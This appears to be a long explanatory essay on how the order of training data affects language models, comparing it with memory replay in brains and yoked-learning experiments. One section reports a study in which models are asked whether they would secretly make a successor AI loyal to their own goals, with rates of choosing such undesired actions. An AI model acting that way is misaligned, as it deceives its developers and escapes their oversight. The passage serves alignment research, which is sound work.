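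In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) sorted training documents by influence, a measure of how closely the gradient of one document matches the average gradient of all of them. They found no consistent benefit from ascending or descending order. They trained 84 small models, most of them on ten passes through datasets of about 10 million words. On the standard dataset, one influence-based order raised accuracy from 46.6 to 55.3 percent for a model that fills in missing words, but only from 54.1 to 55.4 percent for a model that predicts the next word. The largest gain, 12.4 percentage points, came from a method that also threw away half the documents in each pass, so order alone can't explain it.

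Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that sorting helped by putting similar documents into the same batch. If so, the order itself contributed little. They trained only one model for each combination of method, dataset and design, so small effects are hard to distinguish from chance.

### Different shuffles, similar models

Curriculum experiments compare a shuffle with a deliberate order. They don't show how much results vary from one shuffle to another, which matters more for a model trained in random order. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined this by repeating the training of an existing family of models, adding 45 runs for a total of ten at each of five sizes. It looked at test scores, internal activity and weights, and concluded that training is largely stable, with some exceptions.

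Each run in such a study has its own seed, the starting number for the random number generator. A new seed usually changes the network's initial weights as well as the order of the data, so the shuffle may not be the cause of a difference between two runs. If the runs turn out alike, probably neither the shuffle nor the initial weights mattered much.

Chang and colleagues measured this similarity word by word, comparing how well their five models, which also had different initial weights, predicted a million tokens that none had trained on. After 1,000 updates, the correlation between any two models was above 0.95. It was highest while the models were predicting mostly from how common each word is, and it fell slightly as they learned phrases of up to about five words. It then rose steadily until the end of training. The early differences shrank, whereas in the urn an early accident can permanently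 affect a child's preferences. Chang and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that the point in training at which a model sees a text doesn't affect whether the model memorises it.

Two models could be highly correlated over a million tokens and still differ in important ways. For example, they could make the same predictions for nearly every word in news articles and recipes but respond differently to an insult.

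Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks learn the examples in a dataset in a similar order. This held for the common image benchmarks they examined and for one text benchmark. The pattern was clearest among networks of the same design, but networks of different designs also learned the same examples first, and the more powerful ones then learned more. If networks that receive shuffled pictures all learn to recognise the same ones first, the cause must lie in the pictures and in how networks learn.

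This is the same kind of evidence Pope cited, and it supports a limited version of his claim: with natural data in random order, the particular shuffle has little effect on the path of learning. Hacohen and colleagues also built artificial datasets where the pattern disappeared, and found that other kinds of learning systems may learn the same data in a different order. Elgaar and Amiri's shared phases suggest that even deliberately sorting the data changes the path less than one might expect, at least in very small models.

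### Recency and conflicting habits

The pretraining experiments above measured speed, skill and prediction accuracy. None tested whether a different order made a model, for instance, more honest or more willing to help with something harmful. The evidence about such dispositions is thinner and comes mostly from outside pretraining.

Training order can leave traces that ordinary tests would miss. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, encode how recently it was trained on the material. The encoding is linear, so researchers can recover this information from a weighted sum of the activations. A model could in principle use it, say by favoring newer facts over older ones when they conflict, but the information can be present without influencing what the model does.

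*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a disposition. It reports 761 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training after pretraining, on 12 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. The researchers trained the models on pairs of topics, such as algebra and geometry, either one after the other or mixed together. Most of the material was competition mathematics.

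The order of the topics had no reliable effect. Across six pairs, the largest difference between the two orders was 6.2 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues repeated that comparison twice, they got differences of 1.0 point in the same direction and 1.5 points in the other. They explain that the largest of several noisy differences can look meaningful even if no real difference exists. Curriculum studies with one run per setting risk mistaking noise for an effect in the same way. Noise could also explain why Sweeney's predictions become less accurate. After 20 updates, the better order may change from run to run, and no formula could then predict it well.

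Models trained on mixed topics scored 4.8 points higher on the sum of the two accuracies than models trained on the topics in blocks. About three quarters of this gap came from the block-trained models forgetting the topic they had trained on first.

Chen and colleagues then randomly divided a single set of problems into two halves, one with answers in numerals and the other with answers spelled out in words. Both sets of answers were correct. Training on the halves in blocks instead of mixing them barely changed how many problems the models solved, but it shifted the balance between numerals and words in their answers by 27 percentage points. In a control where both halves used numerals, the shift was half a point. In Chen and colleagues' theory, the last block has the most influence because no later training moves the weights back, as in the one-weight example.

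The effect almost vanished when each training problem was labeled with the convention to use. The model could then learn both conventions and apply the one on the label.

The result was more robust than the effect of topic order. It appeared with all eleven random seeds that the researchers added to check it, six on newly divided data and five on a second family of models. Their theory warrants more caution because it assumes a much simpler learner and predicts only the direction of effects, not their size. Of the 26 predictions they registered in advance, 18 held up and five failed. The researchers also created the conflicts themselves, and a preference for numerals is very different from a value.

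Even so, the experiment suggests that order might matter for values, because people who write online disagree about what is right and so give the model conflicting examples of how to judge and behave. Where the context doesn't show whose view a text expresses, shuffled training should leave the model with a mixture that reflects how common each view is. A long block of one-sided text at the end of training, such as material developers select for that stage, could shift the mixture toward that side.

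## How shuffled frontier pretraining really is

Developers shuffle the text within each stage of pretraining, but they also decide which text belongs to which stage. Olmo 3 had three stages: ordinary pretraining, mid-training on selected text, and training on long documents, which raised the amount of text the model could process at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. The mixture of text therefore changed twice, although the order was random within each stage.

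### Three stages in Olmo 3

For the version with 7 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues used 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage, 100 billion in the second and 50 billion in the third. The later stages are short by comparison:

mid-training: 100 / (5,930 + 100 + 50) = 1.6 percent of all tokens

mid-training and long documents: 150 / 6,080 = 2.5 percent of all tokens

But the mixture changed sharply between the first two stages. The table gives each kind of text as a percentage of the stage, with similar sources added together.

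| Kind of text | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1 | 27.4 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Code | 6.9 | 20.0 |
| Mathematical web pages, papers and problems | 3.4 | 19.2 |
| Questions with answers | None added | 13.9 |
| Written-out reasoning | None added | 8.3 |
| Instructions with responses | None added | 6.1 |

Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept the last three kinds out of the first stage, so Olmo 3's training data included no dedicated examples of an assistant responding to instructions until the final 2.5 percent of tokens.

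Some text also appeared more than once within a stage. The code collection contained 137 billion tokens, but pretraining used 409 billion tokens of code, so the model trained on the collection about three times on average. It trained on the mathematical web pages about four and a half times.

The developers also changed the learning rate schedule to fit the data. The smaller model's learning rate followed a curve planned for 5 trillion tokens, until they stretched the second half so that it covered all 5.93 trillion. They stopped pretraining the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, after 5.5 trillion tokens, slightly before its learning rate reached the planned minimum.

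The content of the mid-training mixture had a large effect on what the model could do. In a trial run without mathematics, code or reasoning in the mixture, the model scored 27.5 on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture. A mixture with extra mathematics and code reached 60.8, but its score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. All three mixtures came at the same point in training, though, so these results can't show whether the timing of the text mattered.

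Text seen late in training can also create habits. In a small test, the developers added example conversations containing special markers, absent from pretraining, that showed where each message begins and ends. The model then produced these markers in its own answers, and its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 49.4 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When the developers used ordinary words instead of the markers, the score was 46.0.

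The developers ran mid-training on the larger model twice, with different random seeds, and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model scored higher in mathematics than either run, by 2.9 and 1.6 points. The two runs must have learned slightly different things but stayed similar enough for averaging to work. Early tests with the smaller model didn't show similar gains.

### Other recipes and missing ones

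The previous generation had two stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that pretraining used 3.90 trillion of 4.05 trillion total tokens for the smallest of three models, 5 of 5.6 trillion for the middle one and 6.06 of 6.6 trillion for the largest. The second stage therefore used between 4 and 11 percent of the tokens. How often the developers repeated text depended on how much they needed. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), they used a special mathematics collection once in a mid-training sample of 50 billion tokens, twice in one of 100 billion and four times in one of 300 billion.

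The length and even the order of the stages vary among other developers. Ettinger and colleagues report that the long-document stage used fewer than 20 billion tokens for Nemotron Nano 2, 123 billion for DeepSeek V3, 400 billion for Kimi K2 and 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. This stage came after mid-training for Qwen 3, before mid-training for the older Llama 3.1, and after training on example conversations for GLM 4.5.

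For most of these models, outsiders can download the weights but not the data. Ettinger and colleagues complain that researchers normally study reinforcement learning on open-weight models whose pretraining and mid-training data aren't public. Companies that keep their weights private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, generally don't publish token counts, mixtures or learning rate schedules for their main models. So outsiders can't check how closely the most capable models follow the Olmo pattern. Their training could have many more stages, or a mixture that changes continuously.

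### Why developers save good text for the end

A small collection makes up very little of the text in the first stage, pretraining. Olmo 3's developers reused 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics from OLMo 2. These tokens made up 10.7 percent of mid-training but would have made up only 0.18 percent of pretraining. Repeating the collection sixty times in pretraining would give it a similar share, but Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the benefit of repeating data falls off quickly after a handful of repeats.

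When good text comes near the end, there is also less training after it that could overwrite what the model learned from it. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives catastrophic forgetting as the main reason for putting the best text last.

The third reason is that mid-training is short, which makes it practical to experiment with. It took about a day and a half of the 47 days that the larger Olmo 3 spent in its three stages. To test a collection, the developers typically mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a model on the mixture and compared it with a model trained only on web text. They ran more than 80 such tests on 25 sources of mathematics and kept five of the sources.

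It is less clear whether a model remembers late text more accurately word for word. Some earlier studies found that memorisation is strongest near the end of training, so Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on removing test questions from the later stages. But Chang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that timing makes no difference to memorisation.

### How a falling learning rate can waste it

The learning rate is usually lowest when the model trains on the best text. Since each update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, Luo and colleagues describe the learning rate as a hidden weight on every example. If it falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, it averages 5 percent of the peak over the last tenth of training. That tenth then contributes only 1 percent of the sum of all the learning rates, compared with 10 percent at a constant rate. These figures somewhat overstate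 how much influence the late text loses, because later updates partly undo earlier ones and no updates follow the last.

Developers have a good reason to lower the learning rate anyway. Each batch is a small sample of the text, so its gradient is partly noise, and smaller steps let the noise average out. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained models with 610 million weights. A model trained on 80 tokens per weight, with a learning rate that fell to zero, reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per weight with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

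Luo and colleagues tested how the two effects interact by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, either in random order or sorted from the lowest to the highest quality score. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on good text that the models had not trained on. Most of this advantage disappeared when the learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, as is usual for shuffled text. Sorting helped less when the rate fell over a larger share of training or ended lower.

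Luo and colleagues found two remedies. One was to let the learning rate fall only to about a third of its peak. The other was to keep it constant and average the weights from several late points in training, which also reduces noise. Together with sorting, these raised the average score on standard tests by 1.64 percent compared with shuffled text and the usual schedule. The improvement in loss could be partly because the held-out text resembled what the sorted models had read last, but the tests are a more independent measure. They think the usual schedule also explains why earlier attempts at sorting, including Zhang and colleagues', brought such small gains.

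Mid-training has the same problem. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs in which models that had trained on web text received a fixed amount of mathematics during a further stage. The mathematics could come undiluted at the very end, or earlier and mixed with web text. When the amount is fixed, the mixture determines when it must start:

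starting point = 1 − (mathematics as a share of the whole stage) / (mathematics as a share of the mixture)

If mathematics makes up 10 percent of the stage, undiluted mathematics starts 90 percent of the way through, and a half-and-half mixture starts at 80 percent.

The better choice depended on the learning rate. When the rate fell throughout the stage, starting earlier with a mixture gave a lower final loss on mathematics, because more of the mathematics arrived while the updates were still large. When the rate stayed constant, undiluted mathematics at the end did best. The best results came from keeping the rate high for most of the period after the mathematics arrived and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 percent. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied when the rate began to fall, though the results measure how well the models predicted the selected text, not how well they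 solved problems.

In two other experiments, too, the end wasn't always the best place for good text. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated text in the last tenth of training. One schedule kept the rate constant until that last tenth, a pattern called warmup-stable-decay that the developers of the small model MiniCPM described in 2024. The curated text helped with this schedule, and the combination scored highest of the four. With the other schedule, the rate fell throughout training, and the same text slightly lowered the score. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes training several models, each with the same good text in a different tenth of the run. When the learning rate dropped in steps, the best position could be well before the end.

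A low loss at the end of pretraining may not be the right target. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights did better after fine-tuning on example answers if their learning rate had stayed constant throughout pretraining instead of decaying. This matters for dispositions because developers deliberately shape a model's behaviour mostly in the stages after pretraining.

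### When value-laden text arrives

The idea of teaching values during pretraining is older than mid-training in its current form. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compared five ways of using human preferences in pretraining. Conditional training worked best overall. In this method, a separate model that predicts human ratings scores the text, and developers label the text as good or bad based on its score. The language model learns to predict both kinds, and users later ask for the good kind by supplying its label.

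Chen and colleagues found that when answer formats conflicted, labelling each problem almost removed the effect of training order. Conditional training resembles this remedy, so if values work the same way, timing should matter less for labelled text. But developers can't easily label everything, and most pretraining text has no label.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Some models also trained on invented news stories, textbook chapters, science fiction and other documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The documents came in two sets, one in which the AI acts as its developers would want and one in which it doesn't. They made up about 1 percent of the text.

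The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often, in percent, the models picked the action developers would not want. The invented documents covered situations from the first group of questions but not from the second.

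| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to new situations. None of these models had received any reward. So pretraining can change how a model answers questions about its own conduct without the process that shard theory describes, although choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

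To study timing, Tice and colleagues added the documents at three points. Some models received 5.5 billion tokens of them throughout training. Others received 500 million tokens, either spread over mid-training or in an extra stage that made up the last 1 percent of training. Before any further training, the documents had a larger effect the later they were introduced. A model that got them only in mid-training changed more than one that got the same mid-training documents after ten times as many earlier ones.

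Recency may not be the only cause, because other things changed too. In the extra stage, invented documents made up half of the text instead of 1 percent. The learning rate also went back up at the start of mid-training, which would have given documents in that stage more weight than at the end of an ordinary schedule. The researchers also had the budget for only one run of each kind.

Later training reduced the differences without removing them. All the models went through the same two further stages, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still picked the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout. In the comparison of timing, the rate was 13.2 percent with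 documents throughout training and 15.2 percent with documents in the last 1 percent. That gap is too small to interpret from single runs, especially as Chen and colleagues found that an order effect can change direction within one run. But the documents placed at the end did nearly as well with about a tenth as much text.

Timing mattered more for the bad examples. After the later stages, the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout training chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. But when such documents came late, some of the harm lasted. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, and they cite other work in which some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. They also cite evidence that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency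 strengthens as models and datasets grow. If that is right, the effect of a late addition could wear off sooner under heavy further training than these experiments suggest.

The later training was also mild by current standards. It included no reinforcement learning, and it focused on misuse rather than the kinds of choice the questions tested. In a separate test, good examples in pretraining didn't stop models from behaving badly in general after they were trained on a narrow set of unsafe answers. The evidence so far suggests that the timing of value-laden text can matter, and that late text has an unusually large effect for its size. It isn't known how long that effect lasts in a leading model.

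Staging therefore gives pretraining only a very coarse order in time. Olmo 3's mixture changed twice over more than 1.4 million updates, whereas half of the infants' bouts of play in the home recordings lasted less than ten seconds. A model's own performance can affect the sequence indirectly. The Olmo developers tested mid-training mixtures on earlier versions of the model and revised them over five rounds, so if a version was weak at mathematics, they could add more mathematical text. But the developers chose the tests and decided which weaknesses to fix, and the model's own dispositions did not lead it towards one kind of text rather than another.

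## Does the brain shuffle its own experience?

A toddler's experience comes in order, but her brain may not learn from it only in that order. During sleep and quiet rest, the brain reactivates patterns of activity from earlier events, a process neuroscientists call replay. If replay mixes old events with new ones, it is similar to developers shuffling training documents. People and language models would then differ less in this respect than the examples of the toddler and the bicycle page suggest.

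McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly gave the best-known reason for such mixing in 1995, in their theory of complementary learning systems, which divides memory between two parts of the brain. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain, learns quickly and can store an event that happened only once. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and builds up general knowledge from many events. Howard, Skorheim and Pilly (2022) explain in *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* that one system would struggle to do both jobs because, if it learns fast, new memories soon overwrite the old ones.

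Suppose a neighbour's dog bites a child who has met many friendly dogs. Her hippocampus stores the event at once. According to the theory, it then replays the bite over many nights, in between memories of friendly dogs. Each replay changes her cortex only slightly, so she can learn that this dog bites without losing what she knew about the others. If her cortex trained on the bite alone, again and again, she might come to treat all dogs as dangerous.

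The theory also explains why people with damage to the hippocampus tend to lose recent memories but keep older ones, which the cortex has already learned. In a simulation by Howard and colleagues, the hippocampus learns ten times as fast as the cortex, but its memories fade over about ten days, compared with about two years for the cortex.

### A network that sleeps

Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022) write in *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* that researchers first saw mixed training of artificial networks as an approximation of what the brain may do during sleep. But mixing old and new data requires keeping the old data, and the brain has no such archive. Golden and colleagues therefore tested whether a network could retain an old skill without training on the old task again.

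Their network of simulated neurons, which send brief pulses as real ones do, steered an agent through a virtual field of food particles. In Task 1, eating a horizontal pair of particles brought a reward, and eating a pair on one diagonal brought a punishment. In Task 2, vertical pairs brought a reward, and pairs on the other diagonal brought a punishment. The score is the share of eaten pairs that brought a reward, so moving at random gives about 0.5.

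| Training | Score on Task 1 | Score on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 only | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Task 1, then Task 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Task 1, then both in alternation | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Task 1, then Task 2 in alternation with sleep | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Training on Task 2 reduced the Task 1 score to chance. Switching between the tasks every 100 moves prevented this, as did alternating Task 2 with a sleep-like phase of the same length. During this phase, the researchers cut off the input, stimulated the middle layer of neurons with random noise and let the connections change without reward. The noise mainly reactivated the strongest connections, which still included those from Task 1, and strengthened them further.

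Sleep scored slightly higher than mixed training, but the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Sleep also couldn't teach the network anything new. If a network had never trained on Task 2, its score on that task stayed at chance after sleep, even when the noise matched the activity of a network that had trained on it. And sleep had to come early enough, because training on Task 2 for too long would damage the old connections beyond repair.

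In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (2020), González, Sokolov and colleagues found much the same in a more detailed model of the cortex. They trained it to activate groups of neurons in one order and then in the reverse order. If sleep came before the second sequence had erased the first, the model replayed both, and each sequence developed its own set of connections among the same neurons. Both this model and the previous one support the idea that reactivation protects old learning, but neither includes a hippocampus, so they don't test the division of labour proposed in the 1995 theory.

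### Recording replay in rats and mice

Researchers record replay by implanting fine probes in the hippocampus of a rat or mouse and letting the animal run through a maze. Some of the neurons there, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, so each run activates them in a certain order. Later, while the animal rests or sleeps, the same cells fire again in quick succession during short bursts of activity called sharp wave ripples. *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition*, a review, describes how Wilson and McNaughton found that cells that had fired together in the maze tended to fire together again in sleep. Skaggs and McNaughton then found that they fired in the same order as in the maze. Howard and colleagues report that sleep replay in rodents runs 6 to 20 times faster than the original experience.

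Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, could estimate which laps of a maze a mouse was replaying. Their mice ran a figure-of-eight maze, alternating between the left and right arms to get water, while probes recorded hundreds of neurons at once. The neural activity at any one place changed gradually from lap to lap, so the researchers could compare each ripple with these patterns to tell roughly where the replayed run took place and which group of five laps it resembled. They counted a ripple as replay only if it matched the maze activity much better than scrambled data did, and about a third of the ripples in the maze passed this test.

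Replay keeps the events within an episode in order, much as shuffled pretraining keeps the words of a document in order, although replay can also run backwards.

### Some memories come back more often

Howard and colleagues cite evidence that replay favours events that were new, recent, emotional or rewarding. In a uniform shuffle, every experience would have the same chance of being replayed.

The mice in the figure-of-eight maze also replayed some laps far more than others, even though the maze and the reward stayed the same. Ripples occurred after some laps while the mouse was drinking its water, and they mostly replayed the current lap. The laps replayed most in the maze were also the ones replayed most in later sleep, with a correlation of 0.86. Yang and colleagues suggest that ripples during waking tag experiences for storage. According to Sleep Review's report on the published version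 of the study, events followed by five to 20 ripples were replayed more often in sleep. But the researchers recorded the ripples without adding or removing any, so the ripples may be a sign of an earlier process that selects the memory.

Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain replays whatever would most improve the animal's later decisions. *Exploring replay* sets out their theory, which rests on two quantities:

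usefulness of a replay = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal would collect on each visit to a place because the replay changed what it does there. Need is how often it expects to be there, with sooner visits counting for more. Suppose replaying one turn in a maze would bring a rat three more drops of water per visit, and the rat expects to pass that turn twice. That replay is worth six drops. Replaying another turn, which would bring one more drop per visit over four expected visits, is worth only four. Replaying a memory that wouldn't change the rat's behaviour is worth nothing, even if the event was pleasant.

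Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, doubt that a brain could calculate this. It would have to test how each stored memory would change its connections, and store the results, without actually changing them. In their simpler model, a memory is more likely to be replayed if it is frequent or rewarding and close to the one just replayed, and less likely if it was itself replayed very recently. Simulated animals using this model learned mazes almost as quickly as those using Mattar and Daw's.

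*The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* found that rats replayed a track more in their next sleep if they had run more laps of it, but less if they already knew it well. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people who had just learned the result of a choice tended to replay paths they had visited less in the recent past. This might protect memories that would otherwise fade, and it works against a simple preference for replaying recent events.

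Much of this research concerns memories of places rather than habits like a baby's reaching for juice. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* reports that mice learning a skill replay it in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps turn rewarded actions into habits. This replay doesn't depend on the hippocampus, so the 1995 theory can't explain it. The outcomes of the mice's actions shaped what they replayed, and the replay predicted how much they improved. If human habits work the same way, rewarded behaviour could keep growing stronger for some time after the reward.

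### Keeping old and new apart

In the 1995 theory, the brain mixes old and new memories, but the theory doesn't specify how closely they alternate. *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025) tested whether old and new memories mix randomly or return at different moments. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus of sleeping mice while measuring their pupils, which widened and narrowed during non-REM sleep, the stage without rapid eye movements. Recent experiences came back mostly when the pupils were narrow, and older ones when they were wide.

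The researchers then disrupted ripples in one state or the other. Disrupting them while the pupils were narrow made the mice worse at recalling what they had just learned, whereas disrupting them while the pupils were wide had no effect on their behaviour. So replaying recent events matters for memory, but it is less clear what replaying older ones contributes.

*Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain* (2025) also points to separate channels. It describes one type of ripple that takes in recent experience and another that gradually updates older patterns. Memories are sometimes reactivated together, but *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* found that this happened mostly while the animals were awake.

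These results are evidence against a random shuffle, but mixing could still have the benefit that the theory attributes to it. In Golden and colleagues' simulation, the network switched tasks every 100 moves and still remembered both. A sleeping brain that alternates between old and new memories could protect the old ones in a similar way.

The brain may also need to replay only some of what it knows. In similarity-weighted interleaving, the learner mixes new material mainly with old material that resembles it. After the dog bite, for example, the child's memories of other dogs are most at risk. If the child's brain replayed 100 old memories spread evenly over ten subjects, ten would be about dogs. Weighting by similarity might raise this to 60 and leave few replays for spoons or staircases.

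Some evidence supports the reasoning behind this. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* reports that learning a new task can damage an old skill more when the two tasks are similar. A network tends to adapt what it already has for a similar task, which speeds up learning but corrupts the old skill, and to build something new for a very different one. The finding gives a reason to replay similar memories, but it doesn't show that sleeping brains choose memories by similarity.

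### Replay in machines

Some reinforcement learning systems replay their experience in random order. A deep Q-network, a type of system that learned to play many video games as well as people, records the situation, its action, the reward and the next situation at each step. It then learns from old steps drawn at random. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, note that this helps in video games because successive moments are so alike that a network would otherwise fit too closely to whatever it was doing at the time.

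Random order has a cost. Imagine a corridor with three steps, A, B and C, where C leads to a reward of 1. The system estimates the value of each step in a simplified form of the usual rule:

value of a step = reward + 0.9 × value of the best next step

All the values start at zero. If the system replays the steps backwards, C gets a value of 1, B then gets 0.9 and A gets 0.81, so three replays are enough. Replaying them forwards takes seven, because each pass moves the value back by only one step. Drawing them at random takes nine on average, since it takes about three draws to get C, another three to get B and three more to get A.

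Simulations of whole mazes show a similar pattern. In *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning*, Zeng, Diekmann and colleagues (2023) found that when there were few replays, replaying sequences led to faster learning than replaying single steps at random. In Diekmann and Cheng's simulations, mostly backward replay worked clearly better than random replay. Rats also tend to replay a route backwards after reaching its end.

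But random replay doesn't by itself prevent a learner from linking a reward to the decisions that led to it. Unlike newborns under Udell's 30-second rule, a deep Q-network can learn from shuffled moments, because each stored step includes its reward and the situation that followed.

### People who learn better in blocks

The brain may mix its experience to avoid forgetting. Flesch and colleagues tested whether people also learn best from mixed lessons, using a gardening game with about 200 adults. Players learned by trial and error which trees to plant in two gardens. They weren't told that a tree's growth depended on its leafiness in one garden and its branchiness in the other.

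Everyone had 200 training trials per garden. One group did all the trials for one garden before moving to the other, a second switched every 20 trials, a third switched every two, and a fourth switched at random. Everyone then took the same test, with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random order.

The group with the longest blocks did best, although it had switched gardens only once in training and the test switched constantly. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* gives its accuracy as 91.8 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for the group that trained in random order. The mistakes suggest that this difference arose because players who had trained in blocks tended to keep the two rules separate, whereas those who had switched at random were more likely to use one compromise rule, based on both leafiness and branchiness, in both gardens.

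A standard neural network did the reverse, learning both tasks from mixed trials but forgetting the first one when it trained in blocks. Letting a network first learn how the trees varied, without any task, reduced its forgetting but didn't eliminate it, Flesch and colleagues found. Similarly, people who already tended to judge trees by leafiness and branchiness gained most from training in blocks.

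*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found the same contrast with sequences of events. People learned two sets of rules for what comes next more easily when the sets were presented in blocks, but the two sets interfered with each other in a standard recurrent network trained on blocks of 40 sequences.

Researchers have since built networks that behave more like the players. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes one in which the garden determines which parts of the network are active, and the signal for the current garden fades gradually instead of switching off. If half of the signal comes from the current trial and half carries over from the one before, then after five trials in a row in one garden, at least 97 percent of the signal is for that garden. If the gardens alternate, the current garden's share settles at about 67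 percent, so the network has trouble keeping the rules separate.

Flesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people learned sports, translation and mathematics better from mixed practice than from blocks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests that people gain from blocks when a short rule governs the task, and from mixing when none does. It compares the first case to in-context learning and the second to slower learning through changes to the weights. On this view, the results of the gardening game don't contradict the 1995 theory, because the theory is about slow learning and the people in the game weren't mainly relying on that.

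The experiment is relevant to shard theory, in which values depend on context. A child spends long stretches at home and at nursery, and these blocks might help her learn different ways of behaving in each. But the players were learning about trees over 400 trials, and nobody has shown that values form this way. A language model can still learn context-specific behaviour from shuffled data if the text makes the context clear, as the labels on Chen and colleagues' mathematics problems did.

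### The mixture still depends on the animal's choices

Brains partly shuffle their experience. Replay mixes old events with new ones, so a person's cortex doesn't learn from experience strictly in the order it happened. Someone could cite this to argue that shuffling makes little difference, but replay draws on experience that the animal has largely selected through its own actions.

If a child climbs 80 times and stacks blocks 20 times, and her brain replays all 100 activities equally often in random order, 80 percent of the replays will still be about climbing. If climbing was also more fun and her brain replayed each climb twice as often as each block-stacking session, the share would rise to 89 percent. Her choices shape what she experiences, and her reward circuits could then bias which experiences her brain replays during sleep. Replay that favours neglected memories, as in Wimmer and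 colleagues' experiment, would reduce this effect.

Animals can replay routes they have never taken. Diekmann and Cheng cite studies in which rats replayed untried shortcuts and routes through places with food that they had seen but never explored. A brain can evidently combine pieces of experience into something new. But those pieces come from what the animal has perceived, mostly in places where it chose to go, and the food matters to the animal itself.

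Olmo 3's developers also repeated some documents more than others, based on quality scores that did not depend on what the model had learned. By contrast, when a rat finds food in a new corner of a maze, the discovery can change both what it replays that night and where it goes the next day.

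## Does choosing one's own data change what is learned?

An animal's choices affect what it experiences, but it could in principle learn just as much if someone else made those choices. Researchers test this with yoked learners, who get the same experience without choosing it. Many studies also include a third group that gets random examples, which allows two comparisons:

effect of choosing = score of those who chose − score of yoked learners

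effect of better data = score of yoked learners − score of those with random data

Suppose people learning a card game score 80 percent if they pick their own practice hands, 70 percent if they watch someone else's practice, and 65 percent if they practise on random hands. Seeing chosen hands instead of random ones then adds 5 points, and choosing the hands oneself adds another 10.

Yoking doesn't show what produces those 10 points. People who choose may pay more attention, remember their own actions better, or get answers to questions they already had. Choosing also takes effort, which could leave them less able to learn from the results. Because both learners get the same data, yoking also removes the effect that mattered most in the urn model, where children's choices gave them different experiences. Nearly all of these studies measure skill or knowledge, not values.

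### Kittens on a carousel

The best-known yoked experiment is Richard Held and Alan Hein's, from 1963. They raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when they placed pairs of kittens on a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanism carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things but only the first controlled where they went. The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried ones showed no sign that they could.

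In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had simply made kittens reluctant to move. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. The kittens later passed the test with the first eye and failed it with the second. A general reluctance to move would have affected performance with both eyes.

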